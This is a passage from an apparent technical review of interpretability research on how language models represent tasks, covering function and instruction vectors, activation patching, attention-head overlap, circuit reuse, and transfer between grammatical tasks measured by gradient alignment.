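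They also converted task vectors into probabilities over the model's vocabulary. For translation from French to English, "English" was among the ten most probable tokens, although the word appeared nowhere in the prompt. This eases the concern that the instruction probe might only have detected the word "antonym". But most of the other top tokens had no obvious connection with translation.

Todd and colleagues introduced *function vectors* in 2024. They built them from the outputs of selected attention heads instead of taking the whole activation. Opiełka and colleagues explain the selection with a prompt that pairs "hot" with "cold" and "big" with "small", then asks about "clean". A corrupted version pairs "house" with "cold" and "eagle" with "small", so the examples no longer demonstrate antonyms. The researcher runs the corrupted prompt twice, once unchanged and once with a single head's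 output replaced by its average over intact prompts. The head's *causal indirect effect* is the resulting change in the probability of the right answer, $y$:

$$\text{CIE}(a_{\ell j}) = P(y \mid \tilde{p},\ a_{\ell j} := \bar{a}_{\ell j}) - P(y \mid \tilde{p})$$

In this formula, $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of head $j$ in layer $\ell$, $\bar{a}_{\ell j}$ is its average, and $\tilde{p}$ is the corrupted prompt. If the replacement raises the probability of "dirty" from 0.05 to 0.20, say, the effect is 0.15. The researcher averages the effect over many prompts and tasks, ranks the heads, and adds up the average outputs of the top $K$ for one task:

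$$\mathbf{v}_t = \sum_{(\ell, j)\, \in\, \text{top } K} \bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

Adding $\mathbf{v}_t$ to the residual stream at the last token of another prompt should make the model perform task $t$. Opiełka and colleagues use the same method but average each head's effect over several prompt formats, whereas Todd and colleagues used only open-ended English prompts.

The sum gives every selected head the same weight. Saglam, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, object that some heads probably contribute more than others, and that choosing a subset may miss small contributions. They learn a weight for each head by gradient descent while keeping the model fixed. They found that the earlier methods didn't work on numerical tasks such as fitting a line. So if a vector fails to transfer a task, the model may still have a usable representation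 that the method missed.

### Copying the state at the end of an instruction

Bigoulaeva and colleagues applied this kind of test to instructions. They call the activations at the final instruction token *instruction vectors*, and tested them with three runs:

1. The model processes the full prompt, such as the antonym instruction followed by "tall", and the researchers store its activation at the final instruction token.
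2. The model processes only a filler token and "tall".
3. The model processes the filler and "tall" again, but the researchers overwrite the activation at the filler with the stored one, in one or more layers.

If the third run gives "short" a better rank than the second, the copied activation has brought over some information about the instruction. The main measure is the change in *reciprocal rank*, which is 1 for the model's top choice, 1/2 for its second choice, and so on:

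$$f = \frac{1}{\text{rank after copying}} - \frac{1}{\text{rank before copying}}$$

Bigoulaeva and colleagues also measured the change in the answer's *logit*, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. They relied less on this measure because copying in a very long vector can raise every token's score at once.

These are the largest average gains in reciprocal rank for the base and fine-tuned 1B models. The published tables list only the ten best layer combinations for each task, so some of the single-layer values are upper limits.

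| Task | Base, one layer | Base, two layers | Fine-tuned, one layer | Fine-tuned, two layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Comparative | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Colour | 0.11 | 0.15 | at most 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Can it fly | at most 0.05 | 0.17 | at most 0.02 | 0.05 |

The gains are modest. If the right answer starts near the bottom of the list, a gain of 0.14 could mean that it rises to about seventh place on every prompt, or that it rises to first place on 14% of prompts and stays near the bottom on the rest. Two other tasks, counting objects and deciding whether a reply means yes or no, showed no gain to two decimal places in any of the 1B models. In the 7B models, the best pairs for the colour task gained only 0.01 or 0.02. The activation at the end of an instruction evidently carries some information the model can use, but on these figures it seems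 to carry far less than the whole task.

### Whether two layers do more than their sum

The paper's main claim about these vectors is that they are *superadditive*. Copying the activations from two layers together helps more than the two separate gains would suggest:

$$f(i \text{ and } j) \ge f(i) + f(j)$$

If this is true, a researcher who tests layers one at a time will underestimate them.

The averages support the claim for the flying task. In the base 1B model, copying layers 4 and 8 together gained 0.17. Neither layer is in the top ten by itself, so each gained at most about 0.05, and their separate gains add up to at most about 0.10. The support is less clear for the adjectives. In the fine-tuned model, layer 3 alone did as well on antonyms as the best pair, and layer 0 alone did as well on comparatives. A pair that merely matches its better layer is superadditive only if the other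 layer's separate effect is zero or negative.

A second copy helps, plausibly because the filler has no instruction before it. The original activation gained more information from the instruction after layer 4, but the filler's activation can't. The copy in layer 8 supplies this missing information. It also overwrites what remains of the first copy at that position, so the first copy can contribute only through information that later tokens have already received from it.

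Bigoulaeva and colleagues also ran a statistical test, and report that the inequality holds to a significant degree for all models and tasks. For each of the ten best combinations, they checked the inequality on 100 prompts, scored it 1 or 0 each time, and ran a t-test on the scores. The finite t values in their tables run from about −985 to −4,999. An average of ones and zeros lies between 0 and 1, so the natural value to compare it with is 0.5, but the printed figures match a comparison with 50. If the inequality holds on one prompt in 100, the average is 0.01 and its standard error is also 0.01, which gives

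$$t = \frac{0.01 - 50}{0.01} = -4999$$

If the inequality holds on 99 of the 100 prompts, the result is −4,901, and if it holds on half of them, −985. These values appear in the tables. A percentage and a fraction seem to have been mixed up, which would have made the test overwhelmingly significant whatever the data were. The value for layers 3 and 4 on object counting in the base 1B model is −4,999, which would mean the inequality held on one prompt in 100.

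The choice of combinations is a problem too. The ten best include single layers, for which the inequality becomes $f(i) \ge 2f(i)$ and holds only when copying that layer doesn't help. Pairs that include the last layer, 15, have the same average gain in rank as the other layer alone, as one would expect if the last copy comes too late for the query tokens to use. For each adjective task in the fine-tuned 1B model, four of the ten combinations are of these two kinds. Choosing and testing pairs on the same scores also favours pairs that scored well by chance. A better test would leave out single layers, choose the pairs on some prompts, and compare the gains on others.

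So the flying task gives some support for superadditivity, but the significance test gives none. The finding that the end of an instruction carries usable information doesn't depend on superadditivity.

### A lasting signal and a usable state

Probing for the task and copying an activation can lead to quite different conclusions about the same model. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (Li, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods at many points in a prompt. It mainly uses Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters and formats the examples as alternating questions and answers, marked "Q:" and "A:".

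At each of several format tokens, they trained a linear probe to classify which of 14 tasks the examples demonstrated. They also copied the activation from that token to the corresponding token of a prompt without examples, and tested whether the model could then do the task.

After the first complete example, the probes identified the task almost perfectly at most tokens. The vocabulary of the examples may explain some of this accuracy, but it stayed high for a subset of tasks that shared their vocabulary. Copying worked well at the colon just before an answer, but in most tasks it hardly worked at the other tokens. The representation that can restore a task therefore appears, fades and reappears as the prompt goes on, while a signal that identifies the task persists.

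The separation isn't perfect. Activations from the colon after "Q" could partly restore a task when copied to the colon before the answer, and Li and colleagues found that the two kinds of representation partly overlap. They also copied only one token and one layer at a time, so they could have missed a representation spread over several tokens. Two counting tasks were hard to transfer at any stage. Even with 32 examples, the copied activation recovered less than half of the accuracy that the models reached with the examples in the prompt. Bigoulaeva and colleagues saw no gain in rank for some tasks, including object counting, so perhaps a task that needs a running tally doesn't fit well into one position.

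The usable state can also cover only part of the task as the researcher defines it. Some prompts asked for several answers in a row, each from a different task. The activation at the colon usually supported only the first answer, and usable states for the later ones formed at the commas between answers. A person might see this as one task with several parts, but the model seems to set up each part as it reaches it.

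This "just-in-time" pattern seems to conflict with the "eager" processing that Bigoulaeva and colleagues describe, which happens before the query. The two results may be compatible, since examples and instructions could work differently. The gains from copying the end of an instruction were also small, so much of the usable state might form later, near the answer.

A model could therefore hold two groupings of tasks at once, one based on which task a probe can identify from the lasting signal, and the other on which usable states can replace one another. In the 27B model, the vectors for giving one antonym and for giving three were close together but formed distinct clusters, even though both tasks begin with the same answer. A probe might distinguish these tasks even though a test of the first answer would not.

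### Function vectors and concept vectors

Prompt format produces a similar split. A concept's function vector from open-ended prompts is nearly at right angles to its vector from multiple-choice prompts. Opiełka and colleagues looked for heads that don't depend on format. They used seven concepts, including antonyms and plurals, each in three formats: open-ended English, open-ended French or Spanish, and multiple choice in English. They ran 50 prompts for each combination, 1,050 in total, through four Llama and Qwen models.

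They used RSA to measure how closely the similarities between each head's outputs followed the concepts, regardless of format. They then summed the outputs of the heads with the highest correlations to get a *concept vector*. An earlier paper, *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025), built such vectors from only the top three heads. It also found that activation patching on more varied datasets didn't identify the heads that carry the abstract concept.

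The two selection methods chose mostly different heads, though in similar layers. Their top five heads did not overlap in any of the four models. Depending on the model, the methods shared 0 to 4 of their top 20 heads and 6 to 39 of their top 100.

In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from prompts with the same format type had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.55 for concept vectors. These are raw cosines, so a large shared component could account for much of the 0.90. Grouping prompts by the cosine similarity of their function vectors would still separate them by format, even though the function vectors are what make the model do different tasks.

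To compare what the vectors do, Opiełka and colleagues built prompts with conflicting examples: three of one concept, such as antonyms, followed by two translations into French. Left alone, the model tended to carry on translating. For the query "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave 49% to the start of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". Adding a vector for antonyms changed the probabilities by these amounts, in percentage points:

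| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open-ended French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The fragments "su" and "dou" begin French words for "sweet", so the function vector from French prompts pushed the model toward both an antonym and French. The one from multiple-choice prompts mostly produced the bracket that comes before an option letter. This example is a single query, at the layer where each vector worked best in English, but the wider results are consistent with it. Function vectors had larger effects when the formats matched, and concept vectors had smaller but steadier effects when the formats differed.

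Adding a concept vector did very little when the prompt contained no examples. It seems that a function vector can start a task, while a concept vector can only strengthen one that the prompt has already introduced. Opiełka and colleagues also patched from one format into another, and this again identified the function-vector heads and not the concept-vector heads.

The concept vectors group by concept partly because the researchers chose heads that do so. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026), which ranks heads by a similar score, cautions that a high score doesn't prove that a head is independent of format or that the model uses it. The steering results are better evidence of stability across formats, though Opiełka and colleagues report them at the steering strength and number of heads that worked best for each model.

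A model may therefore seem to treat a contrastive pair as one task or two, depending on which heads one examines. The heads that best match the human label may not be the ones that cause the model to perform the task. It is still unknown whether the two sets of heads work together, for example with one recognising the concept and the other carrying it out, or whether the concept-vector heads are only a backup.

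### The swap test

The swap suggested earlier, from an antonym prompt into a comparative one, would test the adjective pair directly. The rank gains reported by Bigoulaeva and colleagues can't replace this test, because they cover only the right answer for the instruction that the state came from. If copying the antonym state makes "short" and "taller" more likely after "tall" by the same amount, the state may carry only the information that an adjective should come next.

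The test could go like this:

1. Run the antonym instruction and store the activation at its final token, in several layers.
2. Run the comparative instruction with "tall", overwriting the activation at its final token with the stored one.
3. Record the ranks of "short" and "taller" before and after copying.
4. Repeat this in the other direction, and with many adjectives and wordings.

Layers 0 and 3 of the fine-tuned 1B model would be sensible places to start, because copying either one alone helped with both adjective tasks.

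The two most important controls are copying the state from a reworded comparative instruction, which shows how much damage copying does, and copying the state from an unrelated instruction, such as the one about colours, which shows whether any foreign state would disrupt the comparative. Suppose, hypothetically, that the model still gives comparatives for 95 out of 100 adjectives with the state from the reworded instruction. With the antonym state, it gives 30 comparatives, 60 antonyms and 10 other answers. The substitution score from antonym to comparative is then 30/95, or about 0.32. The 60 antonyms are more informative than the score, because a damaged state could also lower the number of comparatives but would be unlikely to produce the right antonyms.

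If the model keeps answering "taller", that may be because the words "comparative form" are still in the prompt, and the query tokens can attend to them without using the final full stop. The test therefore needs a second version that replaces the comparative instruction with filler, as in the 2026 study. The filler version shows whether the state can set a task without help, while the full prompt shows whether it can override an instruction that is still there.

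Bigoulaeva and colleagues don't report a swap between their contrastive tasks. Hendel and colleagues ran a close relative of it, with examples in place of instructions. They gave a model examples of one task, inserted the task vector for another task with the same kind of input, and measured how often the model performed the inserted task:

| Task in the examples | Inserted task | Accuracy on the examples' task, nothing inserted | Accuracy on the inserted task |
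|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | Capital letter | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Last item of a list | First item of a list | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Past tense | "-ing" form | 0.96 | 0.95 |

The model mostly performed the inserted vector's task, even though the prompt still contained examples of the other task. For these pairs, the state at the last token therefore isn't interchangeable between tasks, and it largely determines which of the two the model performs. The verb pair is also fairly close to the adjectives, since both verb tasks change the form of a given word.

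This doesn't show what would happen with instructions. Hendel and colleagues took their vectors after a dummy query, from the last token before the answer, which is also where Li and colleagues found usable states. The final instruction token comes earlier, before any query. When Hendel and colleagues tried to make the vector independent of the query by blocking attention to the query instead of using a dummy, performance was poor. A swap at the end of an instruction might work less well for the same reason.

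Even a perfect swap wouldn't show whether the model had switched to a different routine or only changed a setting within the same one. Telling these apart requires examining the components that later act on the transferred state.

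## Shared attention heads and circuits

Researchers can compare the components behind two tasks by listing the attention heads each task depends on and counting those on both lists.

### Measuring overlap

A common measure is the *Jaccard index*. For two sets of heads, $H_A$ and $H_B$, it is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them:

$$J(H_A, H_B) = \frac{|H_A \cap H_B|}{|H_A \cup H_B|}$$

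The Jaccard index is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. If two tasks each use 20 heads and share 7, the sets contain 20 + 20 − 7 = 33 different heads, so the index is 7/33, or about 0.21. The same 7 heads are 35% of either set, so it's worth checking which denominator a published percentage uses.

Two sets of $K$ heads chosen at random from a model with $N$ heads share $K^2/N$ heads on average. For sets of 20 in a model with 672 heads, that is about 0.6 heads. An overlap of 7 is therefore strong evidence that the sets are related, even though 13 of the 20 heads in each set are not in the other.

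Chance overlap raises the index much more when the sets of heads are large. If each task uses a random fraction $p$ of the heads, the expected index is roughly $p/(2-p)$. This is 0.05 when each task uses a tenth of the heads and 0.82 when each uses nine tenths, so a high index means little if nearly every head is active in every task.

Tasks can also use the same heads with different connections. Suppose head 1 feeds head 3 and head 2 feeds head 4 in one task's circuit, while head 1 feeds head 4 and head 2 feeds head 3 in another's. The two circuits have a Jaccard index of 1 for heads and 0 for connections.

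### One task in two forms

A prompt can tell a model to name a country's capital, or it can give examples, such as Japan with Tokyo and Chile with Santiago. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, tested whether instructions and examples engage the same attention heads. They used about 50 simple datasets, including antonyms, plurals and translation, and focused on Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters.

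A much larger model wrote the instructions after seeing examples of each task, and Davidson and colleagues kept the five that worked best. They ranked heads by causal indirect effect, the same measure used for function vectors built from examples. In the corrupted prompts used to measure this effect, uninformative text replaced the instruction. They used the 20 heads with the highest average effects to build a function vector for each task. In the best models, adding this vector raised accuracy on prompts without instructions from below 20% to above 50%.

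The top 20 attention heads for instructions and the top 20 for examples had 7 heads in common in Llama-3.2-3B and 4 in Llama-3.1-8B, in both the base and post-trained versions. The Jaccard indices are 0.21 and 0.11, so by this measure what a person would call one task looks more like two. The overlap is still at least ten times what would be expected by chance.

Variation in the wording of instructions doesn't seem to explain the low overlap, because the top heads changed little between short and long instructions. The cutoff of 20 heads may explain some of it. Depending on the model, the average effect of the top heads for examples was 2.2 to 4.8 times that of the top heads for instructions, which suggests that instruction following is spread over more heads. If so, a list of 20 leaves out more of the mechanism for instructions, and some shared heads may rank just below the cutoff.

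The choice of uninformative text also affects which heads are identified. Davidson and colleagues used random-looking sequences of tokens, passages from Wikipedia, and instructions for other tasks, and averaged the results. The top heads were broadly similar, but one kind of text gave somewhat different heads from the other two. Davidson and colleagues point out that another task's instruction still sets a task, so comparing against it may pick out heads specific to one task, such as antonyms. Comparing against a Wikipedia passage may also pick out heads that respond to being given any task. Researchers who want to know whether a model separates two tasks would presumably prefer to compare against another task's instruction.

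If instructions and examples lead to different representations, their function vectors might complement each other. Adding both usually worked better than adding either one, except in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, where the chosen layer seems to have been a poor one. But adding two vectors is also a larger intervention than adding one. To control for this, Davidson and colleagues added the same vector twice, which did about as well as adding the two different vectors for some models and tests. The advantage of different vectors was clearer at each model's best layer. Some of the benefit therefore comes from the size of the intervention, and the study doesn't establish how much comes from the vectors carrying different information.

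### Mixing heads and activations

Davidson and colleagues also built mixed function vectors by choosing attention heads using one form of prompt, either instructions or examples, and taking those heads' average outputs from the other form. Accuracy was always lower than with unmixed vectors, but it usually fell less when the heads came from instructions and the outputs from examples than the other way round. Vectors built from unrelated heads, or from the heads with the smallest effects, did no better than adding no vector, so the mixed vectors do contain some information about the task.

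They explain the asymmetry with the heads' average causal effects. These are the values for the post-trained Llama-3.1-8B, in percentage points of probability for the right answer:

| Heads chosen using | Effect in prompts with examples | Effect in prompts with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 1.47 | 0.19 |
| Instructions | 0.37 | 0.67 |

Attention heads chosen using instructions have an effect of 0.37 when the prompt gives examples, while heads chosen using examples have an effect of only 0.19 when the prompt gives instructions. Davidson and colleagues take this as evidence that following instructions relies on heads that also play a minor role in learning from examples, whereas the heads used for learning from examples are less useful for following instructions.

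But effects are generally larger for the top heads in prompts with examples, and adjusting for this removes the asymmetry. The instruction heads have 25% of the effect of the best example heads (0.37 out of 1.47), and the example heads have 28% of the effect of the best instruction heads (0.19 out of 0.67). The gap is wider in the other three main models, at 16–23% for the instruction heads and 33–50% for the example heads. The paper notes that the *median* head has a larger effect with instructions, but that isn't enough to compare the top heads.

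The accuracy results are harder to dismiss, but the two mixed vectors differ in both their heads and their outputs. If outputs from examples carry a stronger signal, they could make up for a worse choice of heads. The experiment is better evidence that the two mechanisms partly overlap than that one depends on the other.

Davidson and colleagues say that their methods didn't find a common task representation, but that they can't prove none exists. They also looked at only one way of extracting a task representation, and didn't trace the circuits containing the attention heads they studied.

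### Heads that name the task

In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a different method to identify heads and found much more overlap between those used for instructions and those used for examples. Their main results come from the post-trained Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models in which Davidson and colleagues found only 4 shared heads out of 20.

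Yang and colleagues converted each head's output into the vocabulary tokens it most promoted, and looked for heads whose tokens describe the task. For example, when the task is to give the antonym of "push", head 22 in layer 13 promotes "opposite" and "reverse". They call these *lexical task heads*. A head qualifies on one prompt if at least one of its top ten tokens is on a list of words for the task. It qualifies for a style of prompt if it qualifies on at least 10% of the prompts in that style.

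Across 17 simple tasks, instructions and examples shared an average of 73% of these heads, counting only prompts the model answered correctly. The heads weren't just repeating a word from the instruction. When a prompt paired England with London and Korea with Seoul, then ended with Japan, head 25 in layer 16 favoured "cities", a word that isn't in the prompt.

The 10% threshold is lenient, since a head could qualify for both styles while naming the task on only a small share of prompts in each. Activation patching gives better evidence that the heads do the same job. Yang and colleagues took the heads' average outputs from instructions or from examples, scaled them up, and copied them into prompts that contained only a query, such as "Japan". Both sources improved accuracy by similar amounts. Outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, didn't have the same effect when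 copied into the same heads. The heads restored from about 10% to 90% of performance, depending on the task.

Both results can be right because Davidson and colleagues chose heads for their effect on the answer, while Yang and colleagues chose them for the meaning of their output. Opiełka and colleagues found a similar split between the heads used to compute function vectors and those used to compute concept vectors. A model could well have a shared set of heads that identify the task and different sets that respond to the prompt's form.

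Yang and colleagues suggest that prompts for one task often differ in how strongly they activate the shared heads. Accuracy on the same antonym questions could vary by a factor of four with the wording or number of examples. Lexical task heads had stronger outputs on prompts that led to correct answers. Replacing their outputs on failed prompts with scaled-up averages from successful ones repaired some of the failures. (Since the failed prompts started at 0% accuracy, any change could only help, so the size of the repair matters more than its direction.)

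### Shared heads with different outputs

The same study shows that two tasks can share heads without being the same, because a head can favour different words in each task. Head 25 in layer 16 favours "cities" when the task is to name a capital and "companies" when it is to name a product's maker. Head 22 in layer 13 favours "opposite" for antonyms and "multiple" for plurals. Forming a plural and forming a comparative both change the form of a word, so it wouldn't be surprising if the two adjective tasks also shared this head.

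A Jaccard index would count such a head as evidence that the tasks are similar. In a sense they are, because the model uses the same component to represent both. But the head's output differs between the tasks, and that difference could lead later layers to a different answer. Researchers therefore need to compare the shared heads' outputs, or copy them from one task to the other, as Yang and colleagues did with capitals and currencies.

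### Different tasks with a common circuit

Tasks that look quite different to a person can also share most of a circuit. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) gave an early demonstration in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, which compares two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, an older and much smaller model than the Llamas. In one task, a sentence mentions Matthew and Robert, then Robert gives a ring to somebody, and the model has to supply "Matthew". In the other, the prompt lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them.

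Merullo and colleagues used *path patching*, which changes a component's effect on one chosen later component while holding its other effects fixed. They started with the heads that most directly affect the answer and worked backwards. In both tasks, some heads detect that a word has occurred before, and others, called *mover heads*, copy one of the candidates into the answer. Between these steps, the model uses *inhibition heads* in the name task to steer the mover heads away from the repeated name, and *content gatherer heads* in the colour task to bring in information about which object the question concerns.

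The name and colour circuits contain 32 heads between them and share 25, a Jaccard index of 0.78. Four of the remaining heads belong only to the name circuit and three only to the colour circuit. The index depends on keeping only the most important 2% of heads at each stage, and Merullo and colleagues say they have no exact way to quantify overlap. High overlap isn't automatic, though, since they report that a circuit other researchers had found for a "greater than" task in GPT-2 Small shares essentially no heads with the name circuit in that model.

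Merullo and colleagues then tested whether the shared parts also work the same way. GPT-2 Medium gave the right colour only 49.6% of the time, and its inhibition heads were active but unhelpful. When they forced these heads, along with one head that lowers the probability of whatever it attends to, to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%.

That rise is less remarkable because the researchers had to know the wrong answers to direct the heads to them. A more informative result is that the mover heads, further along in the model, attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the name circuit. So the inhibition heads can affect the mover heads in the colour task in the same way as in the name task, even though the model doesn't normally make good use of this.

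*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) warns against assuming that a circuit will or won't be reused in a new setting. It describes later work by Nainani and colleagues, who tested the name circuit on variations of the prompt and found that the model reused it with extra connections. The paper also compares two tasks but notes that both call for a yes or a no, so the components they share might help produce that kind of answer instead of contributing to the reasoning before it. The same concern would apply to any two tasks that people distinguish by subject but that share an answer format.

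### Heads behind the adjective and animal tasks

The evidence for the contrastive pairs themselves comes from the path-tracing analysis by Bigoulaeva and colleagues. They believe that instruction vectors from different layers interact, so they wanted a method that doesn't test components one at a time. For each prompt, they replaced every non-linear step in the model with a linear one that gives the same result on that prompt. The computation then becomes a sum of *paths*, each leading from one token to the answer, often through several attention heads.

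There were too many paths to examine, so the researchers followed only the connections to the $k$ tokens that each head attended to most, starting with $k = 1$. They kept a path if its contribution alone placed the right answer among the top 100 tokens. A head's *activity* at the final instruction token is how often it lies on a kept path that starts at that token.

For the comparative, antonym and colour instructions, the pattern of active heads was nearly identical in the first two layers and began to differ later. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that largely the same early circuit builds the instruction vector for each task, and that this vector then selects a task-specific circuit in later layers.

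The flying instruction fits this pattern only at its first full stop, after "state whether or not it can fly". Head activity there most closely resembled activity at the end of the colour instruction. At the final full stop, after the request to print "yes" or "no", it differed markedly from both. Head activity thus seems to depend less on the change from colour to flight than on the added sentence about format. This observation is promising but tentative, because this part of the analysis covers only $k = 1$ and compares plots without overlap scores.

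For the adjectives there are numbers, but they are easy to confuse with some others. The main text of the paper has a table of Jaccard indices, with values up to 0.91, that compares $k = 1$ with $k = 2$ *within* each task. It shows how much the active heads depend on the settings of the tracing method, not how similar antonyms and comparatives are. The comparison between the tasks is in an appendix. These are its values at the final instruction token for the 1B models:

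| Version | $k$ | Layers 0–2 | Layers 6–9 | Layers 10–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 0.762 | 0.500 | 0.714 |
| Fine-tuned | 1 | 0.952 | 0.333 | 0.727 |
| Preference-trained | 1 | 0.909 | 0.286 | 0.500 |
| Base | 2 | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.577 |
| Fine-tuned | 2 | 0.933 | 0.667 | 0.750 |
| Preference-trained | 2 | 0.935 | 0.700 | 0.826 |

The early layers have the highest overlap in every row, possibly in part because both instructions end in a full stop. At the token before the full stop, where the words differ, the early-layer index was no higher than 0.375 with $k = 1$. But identical tokens can't be the whole explanation, because the token after the full stop belongs to the query, which is also the same in both prompts, and the early-layer index there was only 0.25 to 0.71.

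The evidence for separate later circuits is weaker. Many of the later values are still high, and the two tasks often share more than two thirds of their active heads. The values also change a lot with $k$. In the base model, the index for layers 6–9 rises from 0.500 at $k = 1$ to 0.931 at $k = 2$ and 1.000 at $k = 3$. More heads become active as $k$ increases, so chance alone would produce some of this rise. The lowest value, 0.286, could come from as few as 2 shared heads out of 7.

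The numbers also don't clearly support the claim that only post-training enables the instruction vector to select a circuit. In layers 6–9, the post-trained versions consistently have less overlap between the tasks than the base model, which fits the claim. But in layers 10–15, the base model has the least overlap when $k = 2$. Davidson and colleagues also found that adding function vectors from post-trained models to their base versions greatly improved accuracy in three cases, including OLMo 2 7B. This complicates the claim, because the later parts of those base models could evidently already act on a suitable vector. Post-training may therefore mainly change the vector that the model builds from an instruction.

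The way the paths are chosen could also make the later layers differ between tasks. A path counts only if it favours the right answer, so heads near the end of the model may differ only because they help produce different words. Using queries with the same answer in both tasks would remove this problem. For example, Tokyo is both the capital of Japan and its largest city.

The comparison also lacks a baseline for the effect of wording. If two phrasings of the antonym instruction also had an index of about 0.75 in the later layers, the index there would not be evidence that the adjective instructions are two tasks. The existing paraphrase sets could provide this baseline, but path tracing took about six hours per task even with $k = 1$, so it would be practical to start with a small sample.

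## Transfer: similarity as the effect of learning one task on another

The comparisons so far don't change the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A researcher can also train the model on one task and measure how its performance on another changes. If training on antonyms makes a model better at comparatives, the two tasks share something that matters for learning, even if their activations are far apart.

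*Transfer* from task A to task B is the change in performance on B after training on A. Let $p_B$ be the model's accuracy on B before this training and $p_{B|A}$ its accuracy afterwards. A model that starts at 95% has little room to improve, so Weber, Bruni and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability of Language Models via Task Spaces*, divide the change by the largest one possible in that direction:

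$$T(A \to B) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p_{B|A} - p_B}{1 - p_B} & \text{if accuracy rises} \\[2ex] \dfrac{p_{B|A} - p_B}{p_B} & \text{if accuracy falls} \end{cases}$$

A rise from 0.60 to 0.80 is half of the possible rise, so the transfer is 0.5. A fall from 0.60 to 0.45 is a quarter of the possible fall, so the transfer is −0.25. Weber and colleagues treat tasks with no transfer as unrelated, and tasks with negative transfer as related but in conflict. Unrelated tasks therefore lie in the middle of the scale, between interference at one end and strong positive transfer at the other.

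The approach comes from computer vision. As Weber and colleagues recount, Taskonomy (2019) arranged vision tasks by how well the representations for one task worked for another. Task2Vec (2019) represented each visual classification task as a vector based on its Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive a model's predictions are to each parameter.

### Predicting transfer from gradients

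Training works by reducing a *loss*, a number that is high when the model gives the right answer a low probability. The *gradient* $\mathbf{g}_A$ has one entry per parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss on task A rises as that parameter increases. A training step moves the parameters $\theta$ a small distance in the opposite direction. If the step size is $\eta$, the loss on task B afterwards is approximately

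$$L_B(\theta - \eta\, \mathbf{g}_A) \approx L_B(\theta) - \eta\, \mathbf{g}_A \cdot \mathbf{g}_B$$

A step on A therefore helps B if the two gradients point in similar directions, harms it if they point in opposite directions, and has almost no effect if they are at right angles. Researchers can use the cosine similarity of the gradients, or *gradient alignment*, to predict transfer without completing any training. The approximation holds for one small step, so they have to test how well gradient alignment predicts the result of many steps.

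### Sixty-seven grammatical tasks

Weber and colleagues' comparison of human categories with a model's own is probably the fullest by this measure. They used BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical ("John did not see anything") and the other is nearly identical but ungrammatical ("John did see anything"). The pairs are divided into 67 sets of 1,000, called *paradigms*. Linguists group the paradigms into broader *phenomena*, such as agreement between a determiner and its noun ("this book", not "this books"). The paper mentions 13 phenomena in its text but lists 12 in its tables.

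Training on one paradigm alone is difficult, because almost any sentence that teaches a model where to use "anything" also teaches it about subjects, verbs and word order. The researchers therefore calculated the gradient $\mathbf{g}^{+}$ for the grammatical sentences and $\mathbf{g}^{-}$ for the ungrammatical ones, and trained on the difference:

$$\mathbf{g}^{\Delta} = \mathbf{g}^{+} - \mathbf{g}^{-}$$

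Whatever the two sentences have in common should cancel out. They also left out every parameter whose gradients differed by 0.001 or less. About 5% of the parameters remained, and they accounted for 81% of the gradient's total size.

This method applies cognitive subtraction to learning, and it depends on a similar assumption, that a gradient is a sum of separate contributions from each grammatical task. In its favour, training on the difference improved performance on every phenomenon at least as much as ordinary fine-tuning did, and it barely affected the models' general ability to predict text.

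The researchers trained a separate copy of the model on each of the 67 paradigms and tested every copy on all of them. They did this for models with 27, 70 and 203 million parameters. The resulting table of transfers is one form of what they call a *linguistic task space*.

Gradient alignment predicted transfer well, with a correlation of about 0.7. The number of selected parameters that two paradigms shared was much less predictive, with a correlation of 0.39 in the largest model. Two tasks can change the same parameters in opposite directions, just as they can share an attention head whose output differs between them.

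To test the human categories, the researchers compared the task space with a table that marks whether two paradigms belong to the same phenomenon. They made two more tables from the vocabulary of the paradigms, as a check on whether shared words could explain the transfer. These are the correlations for the largest model:

| Compared with | Transfer | Gradient alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Same phenomenon | 0.33 | 0.44 |
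| Shared vocabulary | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Difference in word frequencies (absolute value) | 0.13 | 0.27 |

The linguists' grouping predicts transfer better than vocabulary does, but a correlation of 0.33 accounts for only about 11% of the variation. The average masks large differences between phenomena:

| Average transfer within a phenomenon | 27M | 70M | 203M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipsis | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
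| Determiner-noun agreement | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Filler-gap dependencies | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Binding | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Irregular forms | −0.42 | −0.62 | −0.97 |

In the largest model, determiner-noun agreement behaves as a single category, but binding, which covers the rules for words like "herself", does not. Learning one binding paradigm had little effect on the others, so the model seems to have a separate solution for each.

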